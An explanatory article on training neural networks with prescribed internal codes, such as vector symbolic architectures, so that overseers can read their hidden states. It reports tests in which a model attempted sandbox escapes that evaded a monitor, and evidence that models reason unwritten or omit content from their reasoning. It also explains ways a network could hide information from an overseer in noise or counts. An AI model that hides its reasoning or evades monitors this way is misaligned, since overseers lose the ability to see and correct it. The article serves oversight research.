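# Training neural networks to use prescribed internal representations as an oversight aid

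## Hidden states and the idea of prescribing their form

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, and each stage produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The hidden state holds what the network has computed so far, in a code that formed during training and that no person wrote. Reading it requires deciphering that code, which researchers can still do only partly for large networks. A smaller line of research instead fixes some or all of the code while the network trains, so that an overseer can later read the hidden states with a key. Such a code is a prescribed representation. The attempts range from small networks whose hidden states follow an algebra of long vectors to a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

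### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token. Each layer of the network updates these vectors by multiplying them by learned weights and mixing in information from other tokens. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state h into a score for every token that could come next. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write each score as the dot product of h with the token's learned vector, so the score rises the more h points in that vector's direction. The model then turns the scores into probabilities.

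Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the training loss. For a typical language model, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions in the text. The loss at one position is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An optimisation algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The formula for the loss does not include the hidden states, which affect it only through the model's predictions.

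Each layer of a transformer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it. The online tutorial *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025) gives the rule as xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + (the sum of the outputs of layer l's components), where each component computes its output from xₗ₋₁. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It works as a shared channel, so what layer 3 adds may remain there until layer 20 uses it.

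The additive structure makes the numbers hard to interpret one at a time. If an engineer applied the same rotation to every vector in the stream and adjusted each layer's weights to compensate, the outputs and the loss would stay the same. In theory, then, nothing in training favours giving any single number a meaning of its own. In practice, the coordinates are not entirely interchangeable. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, provisionally traces this to Adam, a common optimisation algorithm that rescales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. This side effect of the algorithm does not give any coordinate a meaning that a person would recognise.

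### Three features in two dimensions

Rotation alone would be a mild problem, since an observer could look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) treats a feature, meaning some property of the input, as a direction in the space of hidden states. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than the space has dimensions, is a harder problem. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

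Elhage and colleagues studied how a very small network stores more features than its hidden vector has numbers. The network multiplies a list of feature values x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h, then tries to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a learned offset. For example, h might have two numbers and store three features of a text: being in Norwegian, being about chess and being about tax law. Each feature is an arrow of length one in the plane, with 120 degrees between neighbours. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others −½. A text is stored as the sum of the arrows for its features. The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of h with the feature's arrow and replacing a negative result with zero (b is zero here).

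| Features present | Dot products (Norwegian, chess, tax law) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Norwegian and chess | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two that occur together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out, so the error depends on how often features coincide. If each feature is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004. The alternative is to give Norwegian and chess arrows at right angles and ignore tax law, which produces an average squared error of 0.05, more than ten times as much. The overlapping layout has the lower error until each feature is present in nearly half of all texts. Most properties of a text are rare, so overlap gives a lower training loss.

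In the trained toy models, the transition from leaving a feature out to storing it in superposition was abrupt, and the stored features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) later gave a more precise theoretical account for features of equal importance. It distinguishes a regime in which the represented features are at right angles, one in which they overlap while others go unrepresented, and one in which the network represents all features.

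### Reading a finished network

One of the main tools for deciphering the hidden states of a trained network is the probe, a small classifier. To build one for chess, a researcher collects hidden states from texts about chess and texts about other things, then fits a direction that separates the two groups. This takes little compute, but each property needs its own probe, and researchers find only the properties they thought to look for. Superposition also makes hidden states harder to decipher. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows almost as the square of the number of features active at once.

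A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the hidden states of the first without a list of properties to look for. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients at zero. Its loss typically penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many nonzero coefficients. It could recover the three arrows on the sheet of paper above if given enough points, most of them lying along one of the arrows. People then look at the texts that activate each dictionary vector and try to name it. Features found this way include one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for emotional states.

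Both tools show that a hidden state contains some information, but not whether the network uses it, which is what an overseer usually wants to know. Suppose a direction in the last hidden state marks Norwegian text and is at right angles to every token's score vector. A probe would detect Norwegian without error, but adding any amount of that direction to h would not change any token's score, so the model's next word would be the same.

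Experiments have shown this gap in practice. Madsen and colleagues collect cases in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), or picked up features that the network encoded but never used. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Different random starting points yield different sets of features, and in one 2026 comparison random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on standard tests, including tests that edit the features. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds the rival kind of model, so they have a stake in the failings of these tools. But Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between presence and use in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They describe the usual remedy, which is to set an internal variable by hand and observe how the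 output changes. They regard such interventions as much better evidence about a particular component, though the results are so fine-grained that they are difficult to assemble into an account of the whole model's behaviour.

### What a designer can fix

A prescribed representation consists of a vocabulary, a combination rule and a readout. The vocabulary is the set of vectors or variables from which hidden states are built, the combination rule specifies how several items make up one state, and the readout recovers the items from the state. In the sheet-of-paper example, these are the three arrows, addition, and a dot product with negative values set to zero. In an ordinary network, training picks the arrows and an observer has to find them. If a designer fixed them beforehand, the observer could skip the search. The interference would remain, because it comes from the number of arrows and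 the width of the layer. To get a cleaner readout, the designer would have to widen the layer or allow fewer items at once.

Designers can impose the form through an architectural constraint or a penalty. An architectural constraint makes any other form impossible at that point in the network. For example, if a layer can only output sums of vectors from a fixed list, its output has that form on every input, including inputs unlike anything in training. A penalty adds a term to the loss, so that total loss = prediction loss + λ × (departure from the prescribed form), where the designer chooses the number λ. A small λ may allow large departures where they improve predictions, but a large λ makes predictions worse. Whatever the value of λ, the form holds only as closely as training achieved, and only on data like the training data. Many designs combine the two methods. The concept bottleneck,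 for example, passes predictions through a layer of variables and uses a penalty to match each variable to a named human concept.

Designers also choose how the variables get their meanings. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a pair consisting of a variable that the model computes with and a description that a person can understand. With labelled data, the description comes first and training fits a variable to it. Someone has to annotate the data, and the labels cover only what the annotators thought to name. Without labels, the model learns the variable first and people look for a description afterwards, as with sparse autoencoders. Codebooks, which are finite lists of learned vectors from which a layer composes its output, usually work this way. The readout shows exactly which entries are active, but people have to investigate what each entry means and may not find a neat answer.

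Prescribing a readable form matters little if the network can compute its output without using it. Gao and colleagues therefore count a design as intrinsically interpretable only if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. A readable layer outside that path would have the same defect as the probe for Norwegian.

### Why overseers are looking inside now

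Many language models reason in writing before they answer. A person or another model can read this text, the chain of thought, so it has been an easier source of information for overseers than hidden states. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. As late as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little ability to shape what they wrote there, which makes it harder for them to hide anything.

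By December, the evidence on monitorability had become less encouraging. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research organisation that tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results indicating that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

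The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

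A monitor that sees only actions is not a full substitute. The institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, in simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can do). In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's escape attempts succeeded without setting off such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs. The 45% excludes those runs, so roughly one run in six ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

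The trend seems to come more from ordinary progress than from any decision to hide reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and to some changes in architecture. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect proxies but still expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence that the link with perplexity is strong. Pretraining aims to lower perplexity, so developers can hardly avoid the effect by giving up that goal. GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, which OpenAI told Mills was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

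Reasoning that a model does not write down still takes place in its hidden states, so the ability to read them has become more valuable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), which summarises interviews with 25 experts, reports that developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods remain too immature for broad safety-critical use. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that the human-interpretable representations inside today's models are contingent and may not last as developers build new kinds of systems. Prescribing the form of hidden states would let developers specify readable representations instead of relying on the ones they happen to find. This would help with unwritten reasoning only if the reasoning passed through the part with the prescribed form.

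### Judging a prescribed representation

Any such design first has to specify what becomes readable. A readout such as "chess" or "tax law" gives the topic of a text, but an overseer worried about a sandbox escape wants to know about the network's plans and intentions, which could remain illegible even if its topics were perfectly legible. Madsen and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee covers specified queries about the model and does not make every part of it understandable.

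Prescribing the form of hidden states can reduce accuracy or require more computing power or human labelling. A form that forbids superposition, for example, gives up an efficient way to store many concepts in few neurons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reported that attempts to build networks in which each neuron stands for one concept had proved difficult, and might remain impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power. Two years later, Madsen and colleagues reported that the drawbacks of their constraints were small and did not grow with scale. The two claims concern different constraints, so they do not flatly contradict each other. The drawbacks may depend heavily on what exactly a designer prescribes.

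The most easily overlooked question is what other routes the computation can take. Training finds whatever lowers the loss, including changes that the designers did not intend. In a residual stream, a rule that constrains one component's output does not constrain what the other components add to the same sum. Some designs leave a route open deliberately. Gao and colleagues describe hybrids that let information flow past the readable part, which preserves performance but makes the explanation less faithful. The prescribed variables can also carry unintended information themselves. If a variable for chess should be near 1 whenever a text is about chess, then 0.93 and 0.97 both mean "chess", and later layers could use the difference to tell whether the text is in Norwegian. Researchers disagree about how strongly training for readability itself pushes computation into such routes.

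## Vector symbolic architectures: an algebra for storing and reading structure

A vector symbolic architecture (VSA) is a prescribed representation in which each symbol is a long random vector. A few arithmetic operations combine these vectors into records, sequences and trees, and inverse operations recover the parts. The designers choose the vectors and the operations before training. In most versions, a structure of any complexity becomes a single vector of fixed length, which has the right shape to be a network's hidden state.

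Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) came out of a dispute in the late 1980s over whether neural networks could represent structure. Suppose a network has one pattern for Alice, one for Bob and one for a payroll file, and adds them up. The sum shows that all three are involved, but it is the same whether Alice sent the file to Bob or Bob sent it to Alice. Critics of neural networks took problems like this as a sign that only symbolic systems could handle structured thought. VSAs add an operation that ties each item to its role. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes about a dozen versions, which differ in the kind of numbers they use and in how they tie items together.

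### The operations

In the simplest version, each symbol is a vector of D numbers, each set to +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. The similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by D, so every symbol has similarity 1 with itself. For two different symbols, the dot product is a sum of D independent random values of +1 or −1, so it has mean 0 and variance D. The similarity therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√D, or about 0.031 when D is 1,024. A 1,024-dimensional space can hold far more than 1,024 vectors that are nearly at right angles to one another. In a vocabulary of 10,000 random symbols, the two most similar typically have a similarity of only about 0.18.

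Binding ties two vectors together. Here it multiplies them number by number, written ⊙:

(+1, −1, +1, −1) ⊙ (+1, +1, −1, −1) = (+1, −1, −1, +1)

The product resembles neither input. Unbinding takes the product and one input and recovers the other. For vectors of +1s and −1s, unbinding is the same multiplication as binding, because each entry times itself is 1, so r ⊙ (r ⊙ f) = f.

Bundling adds vectors, and the sum stays similar to everything in it. (The VSA literature also calls this superposition, a word that has a different sense in work on learned features.)

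Permutation shuffles the numbers of a vector in a fixed way, for example by moving each one place along. It is useful because multiplication ignores order and cancels repeats. If each letter has a vector of +1s and −1s, and a word is the product of its letters, "noon" and "deed" both come out as a row of +1s. Shuffling each letter's vector a number of times according to its position gives the two words different vectors. Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) used codes of this kind for three-letter sequences to recognise which of 21 languages a text was in, in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*.

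Unbinding usually returns a noisy version of a symbol's vector, so the last step of reading, called cleanup, is to compare it with every vector in the vocabulary and take the most similar one.

### Three pairs in 1,024 dimensions

To store the message from Alice to Bob, draw random vectors r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the roles "sender", "recipient" and "object", and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the fillers "Alice", "Bob" and "payroll file". The record is

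s = r₁⊙f₁ + r₂⊙f₂ + r₃⊙f₃

To find the recipient, multiply by r₂:

r₂⊙s = f₂ + r₂⊙r₁⊙f₁ + r₂⊙r₃⊙f₃

The first term is exactly Bob's vector. Each of the other terms is a product of three unrelated random vectors, so it is also a random list of +1s and −1s. These other terms are called crosstalk.

Cleanup scores every symbol in the vocabulary by its similarity to r₂⊙s. Bob's score is 1 plus two chance similarities, each with variance 1/1,024. These similarities are unrelated, so their variances add, and the score has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/1,024), about 0.044. Carol, who has nothing to do with the message, has no exact match, only three chance similarities, so her score has mean 0 and standard deviation √(3/1,024), about 0.054. Alice's score has the same distribution as Carol's because Alice is in the record under a different role. The right answer typically scores more than 18 standard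 deviations above a wrong one, so cleanup will almost never fail.

By the same reasoning, for k pairs in D dimensions, the right filler's score has mean 1 and standard deviation √((k−1)/D), and a wrong filler's score has mean 0 and standard deviation √(k/D).

### A hundred pairs

The gap between the right filler's score and a given wrong one's has mean 1 and variance (2k−1)/D. The chance that this wrong symbol comes out ahead is therefore

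Φ(−√(D/(2k−1)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A vocabulary of 1,000 symbols contains 999 wrong ones, so multiplying by 999 gives the number expected to beat the right answer.

| Pairs stored | Spread of right score (around 1) | Spread of wrong scores (around 0) | Wrong symbols expected ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.054 | practically 0 |
| 30 | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.02 |
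| 50 | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.311 | 0.313 | 11.6 |

With 100 pairs, about a dozen wrong symbols outscore the right one on average, mostly because of cases where the right symbol scores unusually low. If the right symbol scores exactly 1, fewer than one wrong symbol beats it on average. If it scores one standard deviation lower, about 14 do, and at two standard deviations lower, more than 100 do. The survey by Kleyko and colleagues calculates the chance that the right symbol comes first by averaging Φ(x/σ)ᴺ⁻¹ over the right symbol's possible scores x, where σ is the standard deviation of the wrong scores and N is the size of the vocabulary. In this example the chance is just under one half.

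Cleanup also returns a symbol when the record does not contain the queried role. For a missing role in the three-pair record, the best of the 1,000 symbols will typically score about 0.18, which is easy to reject. In the 100-pair record, the best score for a missing role would be about 1, the same as for a real filler.

Wider vectors fix the problem, and keeping errors to about 1% with this vocabulary requires a width D of roughly 18 × (2k−1), or about 3,600 for 100 pairs. Vocabulary size matters much less than the number of pairs, since going from a thousand symbols to a million requires vectors only about 1.7 times as wide. The interference is the same as with the three arrows in the plane, except that here the designer can calculate the error before building anything.

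Capacity estimates depend heavily on what counts as a successful reading. *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (2020) found that a sum of 1,024-dimensional vectors can hold roughly 200 items, or 100 under a stricter threshold. The looser threshold is a similarity of 2/√D, twice the standard deviation of a chance similarity, and about 23 in every 1,000 absent symbols would also exceed it. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) puts the capacity of many vector symbolic architectures at about half a bit per number in the vector. At that rate, 1,024 numbers can hold about 50 symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000, which is about where the errors in the table become serious.

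### Three ways to bind

The tensor product is the oldest of the main schemes. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, proposed binding two vectors by multiplying each number in one by each number in the other and keeping all the products. Two vectors of three numbers each produce a table of nine products. If the role vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), unbinding recovers each filler without crosstalk, even from a sum of many pairs.

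The disadvantage of tensor products is their size. Binding two vectors of 1,024 numbers gives a table of 1,048,576 numbers, and binding a third gives more than a billion. Binding two vectors of 32 numbers gives a table of only 1,024, but then at most 32 roles can be linearly independent.

The later schemes compress this table back to the original length. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) used circular convolution, which sums the table along its wrapped-around diagonals. For a = (a₀, a₁, a₂) and b = (b₀, b₁, b₂), the first number of the bound vector is a₀b₀ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, and the other two follow the same pattern. Elementwise multiplication keeps only the main diagonal (a₀b₀, a₁b₁, a₂b₂). Compression introduces the crosstalk, but it also keeps vectors the same length through repeated binding, so a record can itself be a filler in a larger record.

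Schlegel and colleagues measured how many dimensions several schemes need to store 15 role-filler pairs and read them back with almost no errors, using a vocabulary of 1,000 vectors.

| Scheme | Numbers in a bound pair | Recovery from a single pair | Dimensions needed for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | D² | exact | not measured |
| Holographic reduced representation | D | approximate | 520 |
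| Elementwise, sums kept as whole numbers | D | exact | 490 |
| Elementwise, sums reduced to +1 or −1 | D | exact | 780 |

The estimate of 18 × (2k−1) gives about 520 dimensions for 15 pairs, close to the 490 measured for the scheme it applies to. Plate's scheme unbinds inexactly even for a single pair, but once several pairs share a vector, it is hardly noisier than elementwise multiplication. A version of Plate's scheme that uses complex numbers needed only 340 dimensions. Comparing the schemes by dimensions rather than memory puts the version that stores a single bit per dimension at a disadvantage.

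### What an overseer could read

If a network kept its working state in this form, an overseer could find the filler of any role with one multiplication and one search of the vocabulary, without training a probe. The overseer would also know the error rate in advance, at least for states that follow the code exactly.

Checking for a forbidden pair is simpler still. The similarity between s and r₂⊙f₂ is about 1 if the record names Bob as the recipient and about 0 if it does not. With three pairs in the record, a threshold of 0.5 is more than nine standard deviations from either value. With 100 pairs, the same threshold would raise a false alarm for about one absent pair in 18, so checking a list of 1,000 forbidden pairs would produce about 55 false alarms per state.

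Checking for forbidden combinations of pairs takes more care. Suppose the state holds two messages, one sending the payroll file to Carol and the other sending a lunch menu to Bob. Checks for "object: payroll file" and "recipient: Bob" would both succeed, although neither message sends Bob the payroll file. This repeats the confusion between Alice and Bob at the level of pairs. The designers could avoid it by also binding together the pairs in each message, but they would have to decide beforehand which combinations to make checkable.

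An overseer could also edit the state. Subtracting r₂⊙f₂ and adding the code for "recipient: Carol" changes the recipient and leaves the other pairs unchanged. If the network then acted as though Carol were the recipient, that would be good evidence that it uses the record.

These uses for oversight are untested inferences from the algebra. The capacity experiments used vectors that researchers built according to the rules, and a network under optimization pressure may not follow those rules. Researchers have trained some networks with such codes, but we cannot predict from the algebra how those networks behave.

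### What the algebra leaves open

The algebra fixes the form of a state but not what its symbols mean. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, 2025) encodes the programming language Lisp in vectors and describes the resulting states as "inherently interpretable". That is fair for a program written by a person who also decided what each symbol stands for. But the paper's general definition of a VSA lets designers choose any symbols, including photographs or a neural network's learned token vectors. If training determines how a network uses the vector labelled "auditor", the network might learn to use it for anyone who reads the file, and every query would still return "auditor" with a score near 1. Learned codebooks have the same problem.

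A reader also has to know how the network built the state. Schlegel and colleagues retell a well-known example by Pentti Kanerva, in which the task is to find the "dollar of Mexico". One record holds the name, currency and capital of the United States, and another holds the same for Mexico. Binding the two records to each other gives a combined vector that is the sum of nine products. In three of them the shared role cancels, which leaves Dollar⊙Peso and the corresponding products for the names and the capitals. Multiplying the combined vector by the vector for "dollar" gives the vector for "peso" plus eight terms of crosstalk. This answers the question by analogy without unpacking either record. But an overseer who mistook the combined vector for an ordinary record and queried it for "currency" would get no useful answer.

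If all the factors of a product are unknown, the simplest method is to try every combination, which means a billion candidates for three factors with 1,000 possible values each. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware* (Kleyko, Davies and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster method, the resonator network. It starts with a guess for each factor. To improve one guess, it unbinds the others from the product and cleans up the result, and it repeats this for each factor until the guesses stop changing. The reader still needs to know how many factors there are and which vocabulary each comes from.

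The most serious gap for oversight is that a network could hide information in what the overseer treats as noise. Kleyko and colleagues point out in their survey that noise in a VSA means whatever is nearly at right angles to the vectors in the vocabulary. What counts as noise therefore depends on what the reader has chosen to look for, and it need not be random. Suppose a network adds one more vector to the three-pair record, chosen from a million that are not in the overseer's vocabulary. The spread of the wrong scores would rise from 0.054 to 0.063, and every query would still return the right answer. A later layer that had the million vectors could identify the extra one almost without error, and so receive 20 bits of information that the overseer never saw.

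How much of each item a sum contains can also carry information. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) suggests using this to record order, by adding the first item once, the second twice and the third three times. Cleanup returns only the name of the best match, so an overseer who relied on it would miss whatever a network had put in the counts.

The survey also describes a check on decoding that could serve as a defence. The reader rebuilds the vector from the decoded symbols and compares it with the original. If the state otherwise followed the rules exactly, any difference would expose the extra vector. A trained network's states would probably follow them only roughly, so there would always be some difference, and the overseer would have to work out whether it meant anything. A stricter design would pass only the rebuilt vector to later layers. That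 would block both the noise and the counts at that point, though not any other path around it, and the network would lose any useful information stored in the discarded part. This too is an inference from the algebra, and the loss in accuracy could be large.

### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has made the broadest case that structured vectors could help align AI. His quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) are graphs whose nodes and links can carry vectors. In *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021), the vectors take the place of words and the graph that of syntax. Vectors can represent any word and graphs any sentence structure, and both can represent other things too, so QNRs can be strictly more expressive than natural language.

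A QNR keeps its connections in an explicit graph, whereas a VSA packs them into one vector. Drexler regards this difference as partly a matter of efficiency, to the extent that computable relationships between vectors could represent the same connections. The bigger difference is that training, not a human designer, would shape a QNR's vectors. A QNR therefore prescribes less than a VSA. It fixes the general form of the representation, but not its vocabulary or a key for reading it.

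In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler expects AI systems to keep much of their knowledge in large external stores of QNRs, because he finds it implausible that a neural network's weights are the best place for detailed facts. These stores should tend to be interpretable, since their parts would usually stand for distinct things joined by distinct relationships. Some of the content could be close enough to natural language to translate roughly, while other content might need a diagram or a demonstration. In the worst case that Drexler considers plausible, people could tell what an expression was about (stars rather than molecules, for example) but understand little of its content.

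Drexler suggests that this could help people correct AI systems as well as read them. If concepts and rules have more or less separate representations, people could edit them somewhat as they would edit a list of statements. Many systems could draw on the same store, so a correction would reach all of them without retraining each one. Stores built from law, history, fiction and philosophy could also hold detailed models of what people value, which a system could consult when comparing possible actions. Drexler presents this as a prospect worth studying, and notes at the outset that the discussion contains no theorems.

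Readers disagreed about how much the proposal would achieve. One commenter asked for a short mathematical definition of a QNR and could not see how the syntax generalised both logic and natural language. Another pointed out that Drexler had not discussed drift, the gradual change of meaning in languages and neural representations. *QNR Prospects* (2022), a sympathetic review, describes QNRs more simply as structures that combine words with neural representations of their meanings. A favourable commenter on Drexler's post predicted that QNRs would make AI systems easier to understand, and might modestly speed up progress in capabilities while helping alignment somewhat more.

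The most important objection here is called "conservation of computation". If an unconstrained network needs complicated, illegible representations to do its job, and a constrained network does the job equally well, then the illegible part has probably moved to wherever the constraint does not apply. On this view, designers who try to prevent this move are working against the training process, which becomes harder as training becomes more powerful. The commenter who raised the objection still thought QNRs were useful as a rough picture of what an AI system knows.

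Drexler replied that the objection assumes a single agent that learns everything, which he considered a misguided picture of advanced AI. In his view, many specialised systems could share one store, each with enough resources for its own task but not vastly more. Knowledge would then stay in the store because the individual systems would have little room for it. Drexler accepted that these systems would still need opaque networks to act skilfully and converse fluently.

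That reply is reasonable for facts about chemistry or law, which a small system has good reason to look up. It works less well for plans and intentions, which a system forms as it works and which need not take up much space. Drexler's design leaves planning to opaque networks, so an overseer could have a fully legible library and still not know what the networks reading it intended to do.

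## Experiments with vector symbolic codes in neural networks

Some researchers have trained small networks to produce a vector symbolic code. Two others attached such a code to an already trained language model so that an ordinary program could do the model's arithmetic. Others have looked for similar codes in models that weren't trained to use them. Only the small networks were trained with a prescribed code, so the other experiments can't directly show what happens to such a code during training.

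### Small networks trained to produce a code

Vankov and Bowers (2019), in *Training neural networks to encode symbols enables combinatorial generalization*, tested whether ordinary networks would handle new combinations of familiar items better if they also had to output a symbolic description of the input. Their code is loosely related to a VSA, but it gives each symbol its own slot of ten numbers instead of adding all the symbols into one vector. For "dog ate steak", the network might have to put "ate" in slot 1, "steak" in slot 2 and "dog" in slot 3. Two grids of nine numbers then link the verb's slot to the other two, one grid for the eater and one for the thing eaten. The three slots and two grids make 48 outputs, five of which should be on. An extra input assigned the slots at random on each trial, so the network had to learn to represent every symbol in every slot.

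In one experiment, a recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step) took in three words with their roles and then had to recall the word for a given role. During training, one word never appeared in one of the roles. On test sequences containing that pairing, the network recalled the right word in 30% of trials when trained only to recall, and in 74% when also trained to output the code.

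The other experiment used pictures of three objects, one of which shared neither its colour nor its shape with the other two. Green objects appeared in training but were never the odd one out. When the odd object was green, accuracy was 29% without the code, slightly below chance, and 99% with it. A version of the code without the grids raised accuracy only to 34%. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to record the relation between the objects, not just from having more to output.

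These gains are large, but the network output the code alongside its answer, and the hidden layers that produced both could take any form. In the recall task, the code was right in 93% of trials and the answer in 74%. So in at least 19% of trials, the network described the sentence correctly but recalled the wrong word. An overseer reading the code would have had no warning of those errors, because the network did not compute its answer from the code.

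Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, placed a vector symbolic code between perception and reasoning, so the answer depended on the code. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver has to infer the rule and choose the picture that fits. They drew a random vector of 512 numbers, each +1 or −1, for each of five shapes, six sizes, ten colours and 22 positions. Multiplying one shape, one size, one colour and one position vector together gives the code for one of 6,600 possible objects. The code for a picture is the sum of the codes for its objects, with each number reduced to +1 or −1.

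The researchers fixed this dictionary before training ResNet-18, a standard image network, to turn each picture into a vector close to the right code. The reasoning stage compares that vector with the dictionary, estimates probabilities for each object's attributes and applies the puzzle rules to them. The whole system solved 87.7% of the puzzles in the RAVEN collection and 88.1% in a variant called I-RAVEN, a record at the time. Its reasoning stage was also about a hundred times faster than the exhaustive symbolic search in comparable systems. So a prescribed code need not reduce accuracy, at least when the designers can write down the task's rules in advance.

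This design also leaves little room for information to bypass the prescribed representation. The reasoning stage uses only attribute probabilities, so nothing else in the 512 numbers reaches it. The exact probabilities could still carry extra information, but the rules that process them were supplied by the designers and are less likely than learned layers to use it.

The main weakness of codes that multiply attributes together is poor generalization to new combinations. A product resembles none of its factors, so the codes for a red square and a red triangle are nearly at right angles. A network trained on red squares and blue triangles therefore cannot work out the code for a red triangle unless it learns the multiplication itself. The image network failed on combinations of attributes that were missing from training, though a code that mixed multiplication with addition reached up to 72%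 on them. New groupings of familiar objects caused no such difficulty, because groupings are coded as sums, and a sum resembles its parts. The improvement that Vankov and Bowers found on new combinations therefore depends on the particular code, not on symbolic targets in general.

### Codes designed for training

Most VSAs are older than deep learning, and some are numerically unstable or slow inside a network that learns. Alam, Oberle and colleagues (2024), in *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture*, designed a scheme for this setting, Hadamard-derived linear binding (HLB). They started from Plate's circular convolution and replaced the Fourier transform used to compute it with the Hadamard transform, which needs only additions and subtractions. After some algebra the transform cancels out. Binding becomes number-by-number multiplication and unbinding becomes division:

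(x₁⊙y₁ + x₂⊙y₂) / y₁ = x₁ + (x₂⊙y₂)/y₁

Unlike multiplication, division recovers a single pair exactly even when the numbers are not all +1 or −1. However, any number in y₁ close to zero greatly magnifies the crosstalk. HLB therefore draws the initial numbers from two clusters, one around +μ and one around −μ, which keeps nearly all of them away from zero if μ is large enough.

Alam and colleagues also derived a correction for records that hold many pairs. The cosine similarity between a recovered vector and the right symbol is about 1/√ρ for a record of ρ pairs, or 0.2 for 25 pairs. Multiplying by √ρ brings it back to about 1. This allows a single threshold to work for records of different sizes, but it does not help rank the right symbol above the wrong ones, since their scores grow by the same factor.

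The length of a record's vector grows as the square root of the number of pairs in the record, so it gives an estimate of that number when the number is unknown. An overseer might be able to use this estimate as a check. If a record decodes to three pairs but has the length of a record with four, it may contain something outside the overseer's vocabulary. Nobody appears to have tried this on a trained network, and it would work only if the network kept to the prescribed lengths.

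Alam and colleagues tested HLB on two deep-learning tasks and report that it matched or beat earlier schemes. The first task was to label items when there are tens or hundreds of thousands of possible labels, where a code lets the network output a vector much shorter than the list of labels. The second was a privacy task that used binding as a rough form of encryption, since a bound vector is hard to read without the vector that unlocks it. The same property is a risk for oversight, because a network that learned its own binding vectors could make its records equally hard for the overseer to read.

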